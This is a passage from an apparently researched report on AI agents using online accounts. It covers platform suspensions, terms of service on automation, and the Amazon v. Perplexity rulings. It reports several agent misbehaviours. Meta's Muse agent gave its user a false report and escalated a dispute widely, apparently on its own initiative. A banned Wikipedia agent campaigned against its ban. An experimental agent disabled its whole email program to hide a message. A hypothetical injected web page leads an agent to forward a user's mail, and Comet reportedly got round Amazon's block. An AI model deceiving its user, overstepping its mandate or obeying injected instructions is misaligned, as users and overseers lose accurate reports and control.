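A second complaint, from another developer, Ed Andersen, kept attention on the story. Google froze his Payments account after he tried to pay for fried chicken at a FamilyMart with an Android phone. The freeze stopped his income from Google's advertising service and suspended his YouTube channel from the programme that pays creators. Andersen did not say that he had lost his whole Google account, and no agent was involved. Those details dropped out as his post spread, and Elon Musk described people unable to buy food because Google had "randomly" suspended their accounts. Andersen's complaint was narrower and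 perhaps more useful to Google, because it showed that a freeze in one product had affected two others.

#### What Google changed

Google responded with a new recovery step and new terms. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that from the next day it would use SMS verification more widely, so that people could fix such problems "in seconds, without waiting on us". By Google's own description, this mainly shortens a lockout, because the system still locks the account and the holder then unlocks it with a code. *Google is expanding SMS verification to prevent automated account bans* (Dent, 2026) nevertheless presented the change as prevention. Google also promised to reduce false positives but did not explain how.

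The new Antigravity terms followed on 1 December. Google had by then described the penalty for misusing the tool in three ways.

| Date | What subscribers could not do | What Google could suspend |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February (FAQ) | Use third-party software with an Antigravity login | "Your account", without specifying which |
| Before 1 December (terms) | Route an Antigravity login through third-party coding tools | Antigravity and Gemini CLI accounts |
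| From 1 December (terms) | Take the login token out of Antigravity for use elsewhere, or share accounts | Antigravity access only, with an appeal |

In the last row, Google now promises directly that a breach "will have no impact on your broader Google account". Sharma notes that the older wording had left developers unsure whether it would.

Google also relaxed the rule. Another program may now start Antigravity and give it work, if it runs Google's software unmodified. An agent such as OpenClaw could presumably hand a coding task to Antigravity and collect the result. It still could not use the login while bypassing Antigravity, which is what got people suspended in February. Every request now passes through Google's own program, so Google can see and limit the traffic.

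Google said its "standard approach" was to disable a single service after a warning, but the February subscribers received no warning. Noah's quick recovery was not typical. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind had publicly promised to fix the problem while the post was still spreading.

### Meta disables the pages of a man who used its agent

*A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta* (Koebler, 2026) reported on 17 November that Meta had disabled a small business's Facebook pages a little over a week earlier because it suspected Muse, Meta's own AI agent, of being a hacker. Joe Thomas, who owns the business, Kong Koatings Epoxy Countertops in South Carolina, had used Muse for several months to run parts of it. The agent made AI-generated videos and posted them on the company's pages, which Meta disabled after Thomas gave the agent access to them.

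Thomas does all his marketing through Facebook ads, and he says new enquiries stopped while the pages were down. He told Koebler the lockout lasted a week. During that week, the agent asked for help from lawyers, Thomas's member of Congress, the FBI and California's attorney general. It also filed complaints with two federal agencies, sent legal threats to Meta and, by Thomas's account, faxed the White House. It emailed Koebler four times, and three of the messages went to spam.

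Senator Tim Scott's office took up the case. Someone from Meta then contacted Thomas, who soon had his pages back. The senator's office probably helped, given the order of events, but an ordinary review might have reached the same result that week. Thomas still filed suit in Oconee County on 16 November, claiming at least $25,000 in lost work and asking for $75,000.

Much of this story has only one source, and some of it has good documents.

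| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The lawsuit exists and seeks $75,000 | A copy that Koebler obtained from the court |
| Senator Scott's office took up the case | A signed privacy release that lists Baby Mia as Thomas's AI assistant |
| Thomas lost at least $25,000 of work | The complaint, which no court has tested |
| Meta disabled the pages because it took the agent for a hacker | Koebler's report and Thomas's belief that Meta "detected my AI"; no public statement from Meta |
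| The agent handled the whole case by itself | Thomas's word |

The reason for the suspension is the most important and least certain part of this case. Bot Mutiny's *Man Sues Meta After Muse AI Agent Linked Pages Disabled* (2026) notes that the published report includes no comment from Meta on the lawsuit. Koebler thought it unlikely that Meta would have suspended the account if Thomas had not connected it to Muse. That is plausible, but the timing is a little odd, because the agent had apparently been posting to the company's pages for months before Meta acted. Perhaps Thomas had recently given it wider access. Meta could also have objected to the videos, the advertising or something else nobody has mentioned.

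It is also hard to know how much the agent did without help. Thomas said that "she filed the whole lawsuit herself" and that he had done nothing, yet he signed the papers. According to Bot Mutiny, he also said that the agent had pushed him to sue. His knowledge of its work may come largely from the agent's reports, and at least one of those was false. The agent had told him that Meta could no longer see their conversations, and Koebler warned him that this was untrue.

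### Cases with a thinner record

In AI Village, a long experiment, the project's own team, rather than a provider, stopped the unwanted thank-you notes. In *Agents of Chaos*, another long experiment, the agents answered routine messages from their ProtonMail accounts and referred odd ones to their owners. None of the study's eleven main case studies is about a provider closing an account. In one, an agent had no tool for deleting a message it was supposed to keep secret, so it disabled its whole email program and lost its email.

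This is weak evidence that providers tolerate agents. The experiment lasted two weeks, people started most of the agents' actions, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. The mailboxes may have looked much like those of a few people who rarely sent email.

elizaOS, a project that makes open-source software for building agents, provides a better first-hand record. In June 2025 X suspended the project's account, which had 149,000 followers. *Tackling Twitter Suspension with Resilient Community Solutions!* (elizaOS, 2025) attributed the suspension to violations of X's API policy and reported that the project had moved its X plugin to a $200-a-month API plan. According to the project's chat summary for 12 June (elizaOS, 2025), it had also lost related accounts, and its automated news feeds needed repair. This was eight months before Bier's warning about associated accounts. The team appealed,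 and one member put the chance of restoration at 99% but could not say when it would happen.

LinkedIn asked an AI agent to speak at a company event and then banned it, as LLMBase's *LinkedIn Invites AI Agent to Corporate Event Then Issues Platform Ban* (2026) recounts. The agent, Kyle Law, was chief executive of HurumoAI, a start-up staffed by AI agents that the journalist Evan Ratliff founded in July 2025 to find out what such a company would be like. Ratliff prompted the agent to create a LinkedIn profile, which did well. In a passage that Briefly's *LinkedIn Invited My AI 'Cofounder' to Give a Corporate Talk* quotes, Ratliff wrote that the agent mixed its real work at HurumoAI with "hallucinated events from his nonexistent past".

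Whoever sent the invitation was probably not applying LinkedIn's account rules, which had not changed, though the invitation makes LinkedIn look inconsistent and LLMBase read it that way. In January 2025 LinkedIn had removed at least two profiles of AI "co-workers" that advertised themselves as open to work. GigaLaw quotes a LinkedIn spokesperson who called them fake accounts. Under a rule against fake accounts, a profile with an invented career would be a problem even if a human had written it.

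Volunteer editors on Wikipedia banned an AI agent that had been submitting articles, including one on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that the agent then published several blog posts complaining about the ban. It defended its edits by saying they "cited verifiable sources". Thomas's agent also contested the decision against it in public, and in both cases it is unclear how much of this the operator had asked for.

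For cloud services, there is little evidence beyond forum posts. The n8n user whose Google Cloud project was suspended for "abusive activities" later explained, in *Google Cloud suspension for “abusive activity” while using n8n (Gmail API only)*, that the workflow sent no mail. It watched for a notice that a payslip was ready, downloaded the PDF and filed it. Another forum member guessed that too much incoming mail had triggered the workflow too often. If the user's description is complete, the suspension looks like a false positive, but the description comes from the user alone. The workflow was also a fixed script, with no sign of a language model choosing the steps.

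### Three kinds of suspension

The better-documented cases fall into three groups according to what went wrong.

| Kind | Case | What the provider reacted to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of terms | Google and OpenClaw | Requests from outside Antigravity | Google reinstated the users and kept the rule |
| Breach of terms | X and elizaOS | Violations of API policy, by the project's own account | Under appeal in June 2025 |
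| Breach of terms | LinkedIn and Kyle Law | A profile for someone who does not exist | Ban |
| Mistaken hijack alarm | Google and Noah | A trial on a long-unused account | Google restored the account within a day |
| Conflict between two systems of one company | Meta and Joe Thomas | Apparently, its own agent's access to his pages | Meta restored the pages; lawsuit pending |

In the first group, the provider was largely right about the facts, and the argument is over whether the rule was clear and the penalty fair. Proving one's identity does not help in these cases. Google knew who its Ultra subscribers were and suspended them because of the software they used. An amnesty ended the February dispute. A rule that limits the penalty to the product concerned should make the next one less harmful.

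A user locked out by mistake needs almost the opposite remedy. Noah had not broken Google's terms, and a code sent to his phone might have been enough to restore his access. Users who are locked out often cannot tell which remedy to pursue, because the notice gives them little guidance. Google suggested to Noah that a bot might be involved, although he had no agent working on the account.

Thomas's case could also count as a false hijacking alarm, but it belongs in its own group because Meta ran both the agent and the system that apparently flagged it as an intruder. Google would have to ask an outside company or the user whether an unfamiliar agent had permission to use an account. Meta could in principle have checked its own records, though it is not public how Thomas connected the agent or whether the moderation system had access to that information. The user who said Gemini had recommended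 a tool that Google prohibits described a milder conflict of the same kind, if the story is true.

How to classify Thomas's case depends on why Meta disabled the pages, which may become public if the lawsuit goes ahead. If Meta says it objected to the videos or the advertising, the case is an ordinary dispute over a breach of terms.

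## Do terms of service let a non-human hold or use an account?

An agent cannot hold an account, because only a person or an organisation can make a contract with the provider. Whether it may use somebody else's account depends on the provider. GitHub has a specific rule for programs, while Google and Microsoft rely mostly on general rules against deception. Amazon and LinkedIn are among the platforms that restrict automated access whether or not it is deceptive.

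### Why an agent cannot accept a contract

Each party to a contract must be able to take on legal obligations to the other. Human beings can do this, and so can legal persons such as companies, which own property and go to court in their own name. An AI agent is neither a human being nor a legal person, so it has no money of its own to pay damages with, and a provider could not sue it to enforce the terms.

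When an agent opens a mailbox on its operator's instructions and clicks "accept", the operator probably becomes a party to the contract. Businesses have long traded through automated ordering systems. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, lets programs form a contract between the people who use them, even if no human reviewed the terms.

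It is less clear what happens if the agent, in the middle of another task, opens an account that the operator did not ask for and may not know about. A court might still hold the operator to the terms, but the provider would first have to find out who the operator is.

Children cannot fully accept a contract themselves, so Google (2026) and Microsoft have a parent or guardian agree to the terms and take responsibility for what the child does. Neither company has an equivalent for programs, but GitHub does.

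### Three sets of terms compared

This section uses the companies' general consumer terms and, for Google, also its help page on disabled accounts and its Gmail policies. Google's general terms differ by region, and this section uses the version for the European Economic Area and Switzerland. The Microsoft terms are from September 2025. Microsoft (2026) has since replaced them, but the company's summary of changes lists none to the clauses on accounts and conduct.

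| | GitHub | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 27 April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | 30 September 2025; new version a year later |
| Must the holder be a human or legal person? | Yes, and a human must create the account | Assumed: a person who is old enough, or an organisation whose representative agrees | Assumed: an adult, a child with a parent's agreement, or an organisation |
| May a program open an account? | No | Not a fake one; no clause on honest ones | Not a fake one, and not with false details |
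| May a program act in an existing account? | Yes, in a machine account; no specific rule for personal accounts | By implication yes, if it deceives nobody and obeys Google's instructions to automated visitors | By implication yes, if the activity is not "inauthentic" |
| Only through an official interface? | No such condition in the account rules | Not in general, though some products require it | No such condition in the conduct rules |
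| May the holder share the login? | Not with other people | Another person may use the account with explicit permission | No; the password must stay confidential |

For Gmail, Google's answer on interfaces will change when its new rule for agents takes effect in February 2027.

### GitHub's machine accounts

GitHub writes in its account rules, "You must be a human to create an Account", and forbids registration by bots or other automated methods. It permits machine accounts, which exist only to perform automated tasks, but an individual human must set up the account, accept the terms for it, supply a valid email address and take responsibility for its actions. Other people may direct the machine, but the owner remains "ultimately responsible".

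GitHub defines an account as the user's legal relationship with the company, so the contract is with this human, and the program is something the human uses. The account is not itself a party, even though GitHub describes the human as accepting the terms "on behalf of the Account".

A company can hold a GitHub account, but GitHub's corporate terms also require "an individual human" to register a machine account. This should give GitHub a specific person to contact when something goes wrong, which a company's name alone would not. Colleagues who instruct the agent are also subject to the terms, because GitHub's definition of a user includes anyone who directs the use of an account.

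Suppose a programmer wants an agent to fix small bugs in a public project. She opens a GitHub machine account herself, using an email address she reads, and gives the agent a token for it. The agent's changes then appear under a separate name, and she can cancel the token without affecting her own account. If she had told the agent to fill in the sign-up form, the result would look the same to everyone else, but she would have broken GitHub's rule that a person must create the account. The rule is still reasonable, because it makes bulk registration harder and means at least one person has had the chance to read the terms.

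GitHub does not require a real name for a free account, so it may have only an email address for the human responsible for a machine account. Its account rules also don't require the owner to label a machine account or tell other users who runs it, both of which X requires for automated accounts. Each person may have only one free machine account in addition to a free personal one, so someone with three hobby agents must pay for more accounts or run all three through one, which makes it harder to tell which agent did what.

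GitHub's machine account rule also makes an owner as responsible for an agent that chooses its own work as for a script that runs the same tests every night, though only the script is predictable. The rule makes the owner answerable for the agent's mistakes, but it does not require the owner to supervise the agent or be able to stop it.

### Google's rules against deception

Google's *Learn more about our updated Terms of Service* (2026), emailed to users in June, four months after the OpenClaw suspensions, announced new disclaimers about AI output for users outside Europe but no rule on agents. Google has instead covered agents in the terms of individual products, so a Gmail user has to work out the rules from several documents.

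The most relevant terms are in the Gmail policy of 13 November 2025, which forbids users to automate the Gmail interface "in a manner that misleads or deceives users" (Google, 2025). The ban explicitly covers sending, deleting and filtering mail, which is most of what a mail agent does. By implication, automation that doesn't deceive users is allowed, so an agent can file newsletters but can't pose as an invented employee when answering customers.

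The terms are harder to apply to an agent that writes in its user's own name. Google's general terms prohibit deceptive uses of its services, such as misleading people into thinking that a human created AI-generated content. People are unlikely to feel deceived if an agent moves a dentist's appointment for its user. They would be more likely to feel deceived by a letter of condolence, and perhaps also by the thank-you notes that AI Village's agents sent to strangers.

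Google's rules on opening an account have become less clear. In September 2025, its *Gmail Program Policies* prohibited creating Gmail accounts "by automated means". The November version does not contain that sentence. Google may only have been reorganizing the policies, since it also replaced the section on multiple accounts with a general one on circumvention. Its general terms still ban fake accounts, and its help page still has a line against using bots to create them.

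If "fake" in Google's current wording means that an account has a false identity or an abusive purpose, Zarebczan's agent may not have broken the rule by opening a mailbox to test an app. Google nevertheless gave automated creation as a possible reason for disabling the account. It may regard every account that a bot opens as fake, or its detection systems may still reflect the older rule. An agent that opens an honest account could also break Google's general terms, which forbid bypassing its "protective measures". These presumably include sign-up checks meant to keep programs out.

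Google's help page tells people not to use its services to "make phone calls or send messages automatically". Taken literally, this would rule out almost any agent that sends mail by itself. Google probably does not mean email, since the explanation under the rule is entirely about robocalls, which are phone calls that play a recorded message, and Gmail itself offers an automatic holiday reply. But Google lists the rule among the common reasons for disabling accounts, so the loose wording still matters.

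The other rule, in Google's general terms, forbids using automated means to access content against the instructions in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website wants automated visitors to leave alone. Site owners wrote these files mainly for crawlers, programs that index or copy large numbers of pages. An agent in a user's browser is also automated, so it could breach the terms by opening a page that the user is free to open by hand.

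### How Microsoft treats AI that acts by itself

Microsoft's consumer terms used to be stricter about automation. In 2012 they prohibited using any automated process, such as a bot, to access the service. The conduct rules in the 2025 agreement contain no such general ban. They prohibit "automating inauthentic activity", which they list without explanation alongside impersonation, fake accounts and inflated play counts. The rule is probably aimed at pretence, so an agent that openly manages its user's calendar should be safe.

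Microsoft's terms, unlike Google's, mention AI that acts by itself. Users must follow the conduct rules when they use AI services that take actions "autonomously or with varying levels of human intervention". A user is therefore responsible for spam that an agent sends, even if the user never saw the messages.

In September 2025 Microsoft added more restrictions on its AI services. One forbids using them without "appropriate human oversight" for actions that could seriously affect someone's legal or financial position, job prospects or human rights, or cause physical or psychological harm. A small business that let one of these services reject job applicants with nobody checking would break this rule. The clause does not specify how much checking is enough. It applies only to Microsoft's AI services, so it would not cover another company's agent that sent the same rejections from an Outlook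 mailbox.

### Platforms that restrict automation as such

Pattison and colleagues cite Amazon, LinkedIn, eBay and the New York Times for clauses like "no bots", "no automated access or scraping" and "no credential sharing", and list WhatsApp among the platforms that have added restrictions on automated access. Such clauses apply whatever the purpose of the visit, so they cover an agent checking when its user's parcel will arrive as well as a company copying a million prices.

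Pattison and colleagues think this lumps agents together with earlier bots. Those bots mostly did what no single user could do, such as collecting a competitor's entire catalogue, whereas an agent can be limited to what its user is entitled to do. The argument is good for agents that are limited in this way. But they concede that agents can also work at a superhuman scale, and a platform cannot easily see what limits an operator has set. They also openly argue for agents' access, and one of them works for Imbue, an AI company.

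X allows much automation through its API but none through the website. The API lets X limit what programs do, and charge for it, without banning them altogether.

### Sharing a login with an agent

To work in a user's session, an agent needs either the password or a browser where the user is already signed in. Providers wrote their rules on shared logins with people in mind. GitHub, for example, allows only one person to use each login. On a literal reading, a user can let an agent work in a personal account, because an agent is not a person. Two colleagues who both direct an agent through the same personal login are probably in breach, because they are sharing it.

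Microsoft requires users to keep their passwords confidential and forbids them to transfer their credentials to "another user or entity". A user who types the password into an online agent service probably breaks both rules, since the company running it then has the password. The case is less clear for a program that runs on the user's own computer and sends the password nowhere. An OAuth token avoids the problem because the user doesn't reveal the password, and Microsoft's terms allow for users linking their accounts to outside apps and bots.

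Google is more relaxed. On the help page, it tells people not to use another person's account "unless you have their explicit permission", so a husband may read his wife's mail if she agrees. It would be odd to forbid her to give a program the same permission. But the sentence is about people, and Google could say that it never had agents in mind.

Zhang and Xu also distinguish delegation from giving an account away. In their definition, delegation changes only whether the user acts by hand or through a program, and the agent does not become a new owner. Selling an account does transfer ownership, and bans on transferring credentials make sense against that. Sharing a password with an agent is closer to delegation, and the user can normally end the agent's access by changing the password. But an agent that has the password may be able to change it first, along with the recovery details, and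 lock the user out. A token with narrow permissions does not carry this risk.

### Who is responsible for what the agent does?

GitHub and Microsoft make the holder responsible for all activity under the account. Google's wording is narrower: holders answer for what they themselves do with the account, and they must also make a reasonable effort to protect it. The difference could matter if an outsider manipulates the agent. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions to forward its user's mail, and follows them. That is activity under the account, so a Microsoft user would be responsible for it. A Google user could object that they did not forward the mail themselves, although Google might reply that they failed to take reasonable steps to secure the account when they connected an agent so easily manipulated.

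The account holder is not always the person operating the agent. A freelancer may run an agent in a client's account. If the agent sends spam, the provider will hold the client responsible, and the client will have to recover any losses from the freelancer under their contract with each other. Similarly, under GitHub's machine account rule, a company engineer who registers an account stays responsible for it even when colleagues give the agent its instructions. If that engineer leaves, it would be wise for the company to arrange a new owner before a problem occurs.

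The agent's developer has little responsibility under these terms. Microsoft makes its users assume "all risk and liability" from third-party apps and services, a category that includes bots. This suits the provider, which needs one identifiable party to deal with and cannot tell whether a bad message came from the user's instructions or the developer's software. It is less fair to the user, who usually cannot inspect or fix the software.

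These clauses apply only between the account holder and the provider. A person defamed in an agent's email has no contract with either of them, and Microsoft states that its terms are not for anyone else's benefit. The victim would have to rely on the general law, under which a court might also hold the developer responsible. The terms can still determine who pays in the end. For example, business users in Europe agree to cover Google's costs if a third party takes legal action because of their unlawful use of its services or their breach of its terms.

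Google owes business users much less in return. Its European terms exclude liability to them for lost profits and cap total liability at €500 or 125% of the fees they paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. The exceptions include gross negligence and wilful misconduct. If a shop takes orders through a free Gmail address and loses €20,000 of business after a mistaken suspension, it could expect €500 at most, and probably nothing for the lost profit.

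Google promises to give advance notice, a reason and a chance to respond before it acts, when reasonably possible. It makes exceptions when delay would cause harm or compromise security. A suspected hijacking easily fits these exceptions, so a user whose agent triggers Google's hijacking detection may lose the account without warning.

### Authorised uses that are still breaches

A user's permission does not replace the provider's, so in each arrangement below, an agent could do exactly what its user asked and still put the user in breach of the provider's terms.

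| Arrangement | Where the terms leave room for it | An authorised use that breaks them |
|---|---|---|
| The user's logged-in session | Gmail, if the automation deceives nobody | An agent posts for its user by operating X's website |
| An OAuth token | Microsoft, where users may link outside apps at their own risk | A subscriber runs OpenClaw on their own Antigravity login |
| A machine account | GitHub, which allows one free account | The same person opens a second free one for another agent |
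| A self-registered account | Not clearly permitted by GitHub, Google or Microsoft | An agent fills in GitHub's sign-up form at its user's request |

None of these breaches requires deceiving anyone, and only the OpenClaw one had an obvious cost for the provider. They differ in how easily the user can avoid them. A person can complete GitHub's sign-up form in a few minutes, and the second agent can use a paid account. The X user can switch to the API. The OpenClaw user can switch to an API key, but it could cost far more than the subscription.

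Google does not offer machine accounts to ordinary Gmail users, but a person can approximate one by opening a second account by hand and letting an agent use it. Google allows a person to have several accounts but does not say whether one of them may be for a program. The user would at least have given a human's details at sign-up, and Google would contact the user about any problem.

A provider can suspend an account without going to court, so for most users such terms matter whether or not a court would enforce them against an agent that has its user's permission.

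### Selling agents while restricting them

Some companies that restrict automation also sell it. Microsoft (2025) offers "Actions", automated tasks that its Copilot assistant performs at the user's request. In its terms of 24 October 2025, it also tells users not to access Copilot with "tools or computer programs (like bots or scrapers)". A user therefore may not send another company's agent to ask Copilot a question.

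Cost is a plausible reason for this rule, as it was when Google cut off OpenClaw. The rule also protects Microsoft's agent from becoming a component of a rival's agent. Microsoft could control the cost without excluding other agents by limiting the number of questions, and it already reserves the right to slow Copilot down.

Microsoft built and operates the Copilot agent and can change it at any time, but its terms leave nearly all the risk of Actions with the user, who is "solely responsible" for them and their consequences. Users also promise to cover Microsoft's losses from claims arising out of their use of Copilot. The same page describes Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only", even though people can buy things through it.

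Unless the law prevents it, Microsoft may permanently revoke a user's access to Copilot, "and potentially all other Services", without notice. A person whose agent consults Copilot could in theory lose an Outlook mailbox over it. Copes reports that Google's December terms for Antigravity rule out a penalty that broad.

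## Can a platform shut out an agent that its user has authorised?

In practice, a platform can usually shut out an agent by blocking it or suspending the user. The dispute in the US courts is over whether the platform can also get a court order against the company that makes the agent, when the user has authorised the agent's access but the platform has refused it.

The main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law from 1986. It covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorisation, and obtains information from it. A victim who loses at least $5,000 within a year can sue. Congress did not say whose authorisation counts when one party owns the computer and another has an account on it.

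### Facebook v. Power Ventures

The older case on this question is *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures* (2016), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Power Ventures ran a website where people could manage several social networks in one place. According to the law firm Patterson Belknap, users gave Power their Facebook login details, so they had authorised it to enter their accounts. In December 2008 Power invited them to share a promotion with their friends. One click caused Facebook to send the messages, and more than 60,000 emails went out. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its network addresses, but Power got around the block and kept copying data.

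The court held Power liable for continuing after it received Facebook's letter. Until then, Power could reasonably have believed that the users' consent was enough, but after the letter it knew that Facebook had refused. The judges compared Power to a man whose friend lends him the key to a safe-deposit box. If he arrives at the bank with a shotgun and the bank bans him, he needs the bank's permission as well as his friend's to get in.

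The court also held that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough, by itself, to violate the CFAA. But the same reasoning would let almost any platform make a tolerated agent's access illegal just by sending a letter. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, calls the decision misguided. Facebook did have a reason to block Power beyond keeping out a competitor, though, because the friends who received the promotion had not agreed to receive it.

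### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. A shopper who is signed in to Amazon can tell the Assistant to find and order the cheapest 24-pack of toilet paper.

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow the browser's AI agent on its marketplace, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, says that Amazon set up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that a new version of Comet got past it within a day. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity identify its agents openly and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Perplexity had declined to have the Assistant identify itself as an agent, which would have let Amazon recognise and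 block it. Amazon sued in November.

The companies disagreed about Amazon's motive as well as the law. Amazon complained that Comet degraded the shopping experience Amazon had tailored to its customers over decades (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called the legal threats bullying. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, it argued that Amazon wanted to suppress a product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

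Amazon's point about tailoring is a weak reason for overriding its customers, who presumably knew that the Assistant would do the browsing. Its complaint about identification is stronger, because a shop that can't tell which sessions are automated will have trouble investigating when a customer denies having placed an order.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, relying on *Power Ventures*, found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the CFAA and its Californian equivalent by continuing after Amazon's letter. She granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. It barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's systems or using Amazon accounts for that purpose, and required it to destroy the data its agents had collected. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported that two appeals judges suspended the order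 about a week later, so Comet users could continue shopping during the appeal.

#### Why the appeals court lifted the injunction

The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 11 June. Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) reported that one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of applying a decades-old computer fraud law to such a tool. On 4 August, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith, the panel vacated the injunction. It considered Amazon unlikely to win under the CFAA because Perplexity had not "accessed" Amazon's computers at all.

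The panel's reasoning begins with how Comet works. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, traces the clearest technical account to a brief that EFF, Mozilla and three other organisations filed on Perplexity's side:

1. Comet runs on the user's own computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the user's instructions.
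3. The servers send back directions for navigating the site.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the browser, which contacts Amazon again.

Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's. The panel then asked whether Perplexity was using the Assistant as its tool to enter Amazon's computers. It decided that the user was the one entering, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent directions, but those acts did not by themselves amount to entry. The Assistant could not be the intruder either, because the CFAA applies to persons and, as the judges wrote, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool."

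They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The CFAA has the same meaning in civil and criminal cases. The panel feared that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access (WSGR Data Advisor, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026).

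Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason. The state statute defines access more broadly and also covers anyone who causes it, but the panel still regarded the user as the one who caused it. The remaining considerations also favoured Perplexity, because Amazon had shown little harm and an injunction would, in Judge Smith's words, "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

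#### How far the decision reaches

The panel found that only the shopper entered Amazon's computers, so it did not need to decide whether a shopper's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. *Power Ventures* therefore remains good law, and an agent's legal position may depend on where it runs.

| | Power Ventures | Comet's Assistant | An agent on its maker's cloud computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who contacts the platform's servers? | Power | The user's browser | The maker's machine |
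| Had the users agreed? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they authorised it |
| Ninth Circuit's answer under the CFAA | Liable after Facebook's letter | Probably not liable | Not decided |

An agent like Grok Bot, which signs in from a cloud computer, looks more like Power than like Comet. Its maker could reply that the user still directs it. But WSGR Data Advisor advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents use. It would be strange if such a connection settled the matter, since a shopper who orders toilet paper through an agent gets the same result with or without it, and so does Amazon.

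McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but stresses that it is narrow. The judges limited it to the word "access", to this agent and to the record before them, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws. In comments below the post, the law professor Eric Goldman cites a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company that supplied ticket brokers with buying software and helped them operate it. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much an agent's maker does for its users. If the maker does enough, it may become the one who acts, though nobody can yet say how much is enough.

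Goldman also asks what this means for users. If the shopper enters Amazon's computers, the shopper is also the obvious person to blame for entering in a way Amazon forbids. The panel wanted to protect users from prosecution, and *Power Ventures* makes it hard to bring a CFAA claim over a breach of terms alone. However, the judges confirmed in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, so a user who ignores those terms can lose the account.

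#### Amazon turns to contract law

On 18 August, according to FindLaw, Amazon petitioned the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The case then went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September.

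*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes a shift from hacking law to contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that the company's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet's traffic is routed, because the panel's decision depends on Perplexity's servers never contacting Amazon's.

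The evening before, Amazon had begun to block Meta's agent, Muse, after Meta declined its request to remove the store from Muse. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaching conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon did not need a court order to block Muse, and losing an injunction against Perplexity did not oblige it to admit any agent.

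Amazon's spokesperson compared agents to food-delivery apps, saying that such apps should operate openly and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison supports requiring agents to operate openly, but it is a weaker argument for letting a shop refuse an agent when the customer already has an account there and could place the same order by hand.

Amazon also objects that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' credentials, and bypasses the personalised parts of the page. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. That would keep passwords hidden from the agent but wouldn't show Amazon who placed an order.

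Many shops turn away even agents that identify themselves. de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, tested the home pages of 555 merchants with two openly automated visitors, a simple program and a browser. At 105 (18.9%), neither could read the page. The share was 29% for retail sites and 43% for the 35 travel sites. The researchers examined four large merchants more closely, and three refused both visitors on the pages that describe their offers. Few sites would have recognised these research probes, which were not working in a customer's account, so a well-known agent might fare better. Still, the result suggests that Cloudflare's block on Manus, another declared agent, was not unusual.

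### The economic argument for delegation

Neither *Power Ventures* nor the Amazon decision settles who should control such access. Zhang and Xu treat that question as a problem of investment. They use the term "delegation right" for a user's authority to let an agent exercise the user's own privileges. This right would not cover defeating a CAPTCHA, ignoring rate limits or collecting other people's data outside the task.

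Their model has three parties: a user, an agent company and a platform. Each first invests in the relationship. The user sets up workflows, the agent company adapts its product to the platform, and the platform builds fraud detection and other infrastructure. They cannot write a contract in advance that covers every investment, so they bargain afterwards over the value they have created together. Each party's share is its Shapley value, which is the average of what it adds across every possible order in which the three could join the group.

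A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the right to refuse matters. Suppose automated shopping is worth $12 in total to the user, the agent company and the platform. If the platform may refuse, the user and the agent company get nothing without it. If the user has a right to delegate, they can get $6 without the platform's cooperation. The agent company is considering an improvement that costs it $1.20 and adds $3 to the value in either case.

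| | Platform may refuse | User has a right to delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent company's share before the improvement | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| Agent company's share after it | $5.00 | $6.50 |
| Gain, before paying the $1.20 | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| Does the company invest? | No | Yes |

The group would gain more than twice what the improvement costs, but under platform control the company would lose 20 cents by making it. Economists call this problem hold-up, in which one party invests too little because another can demand a share of the return once the money is spent.

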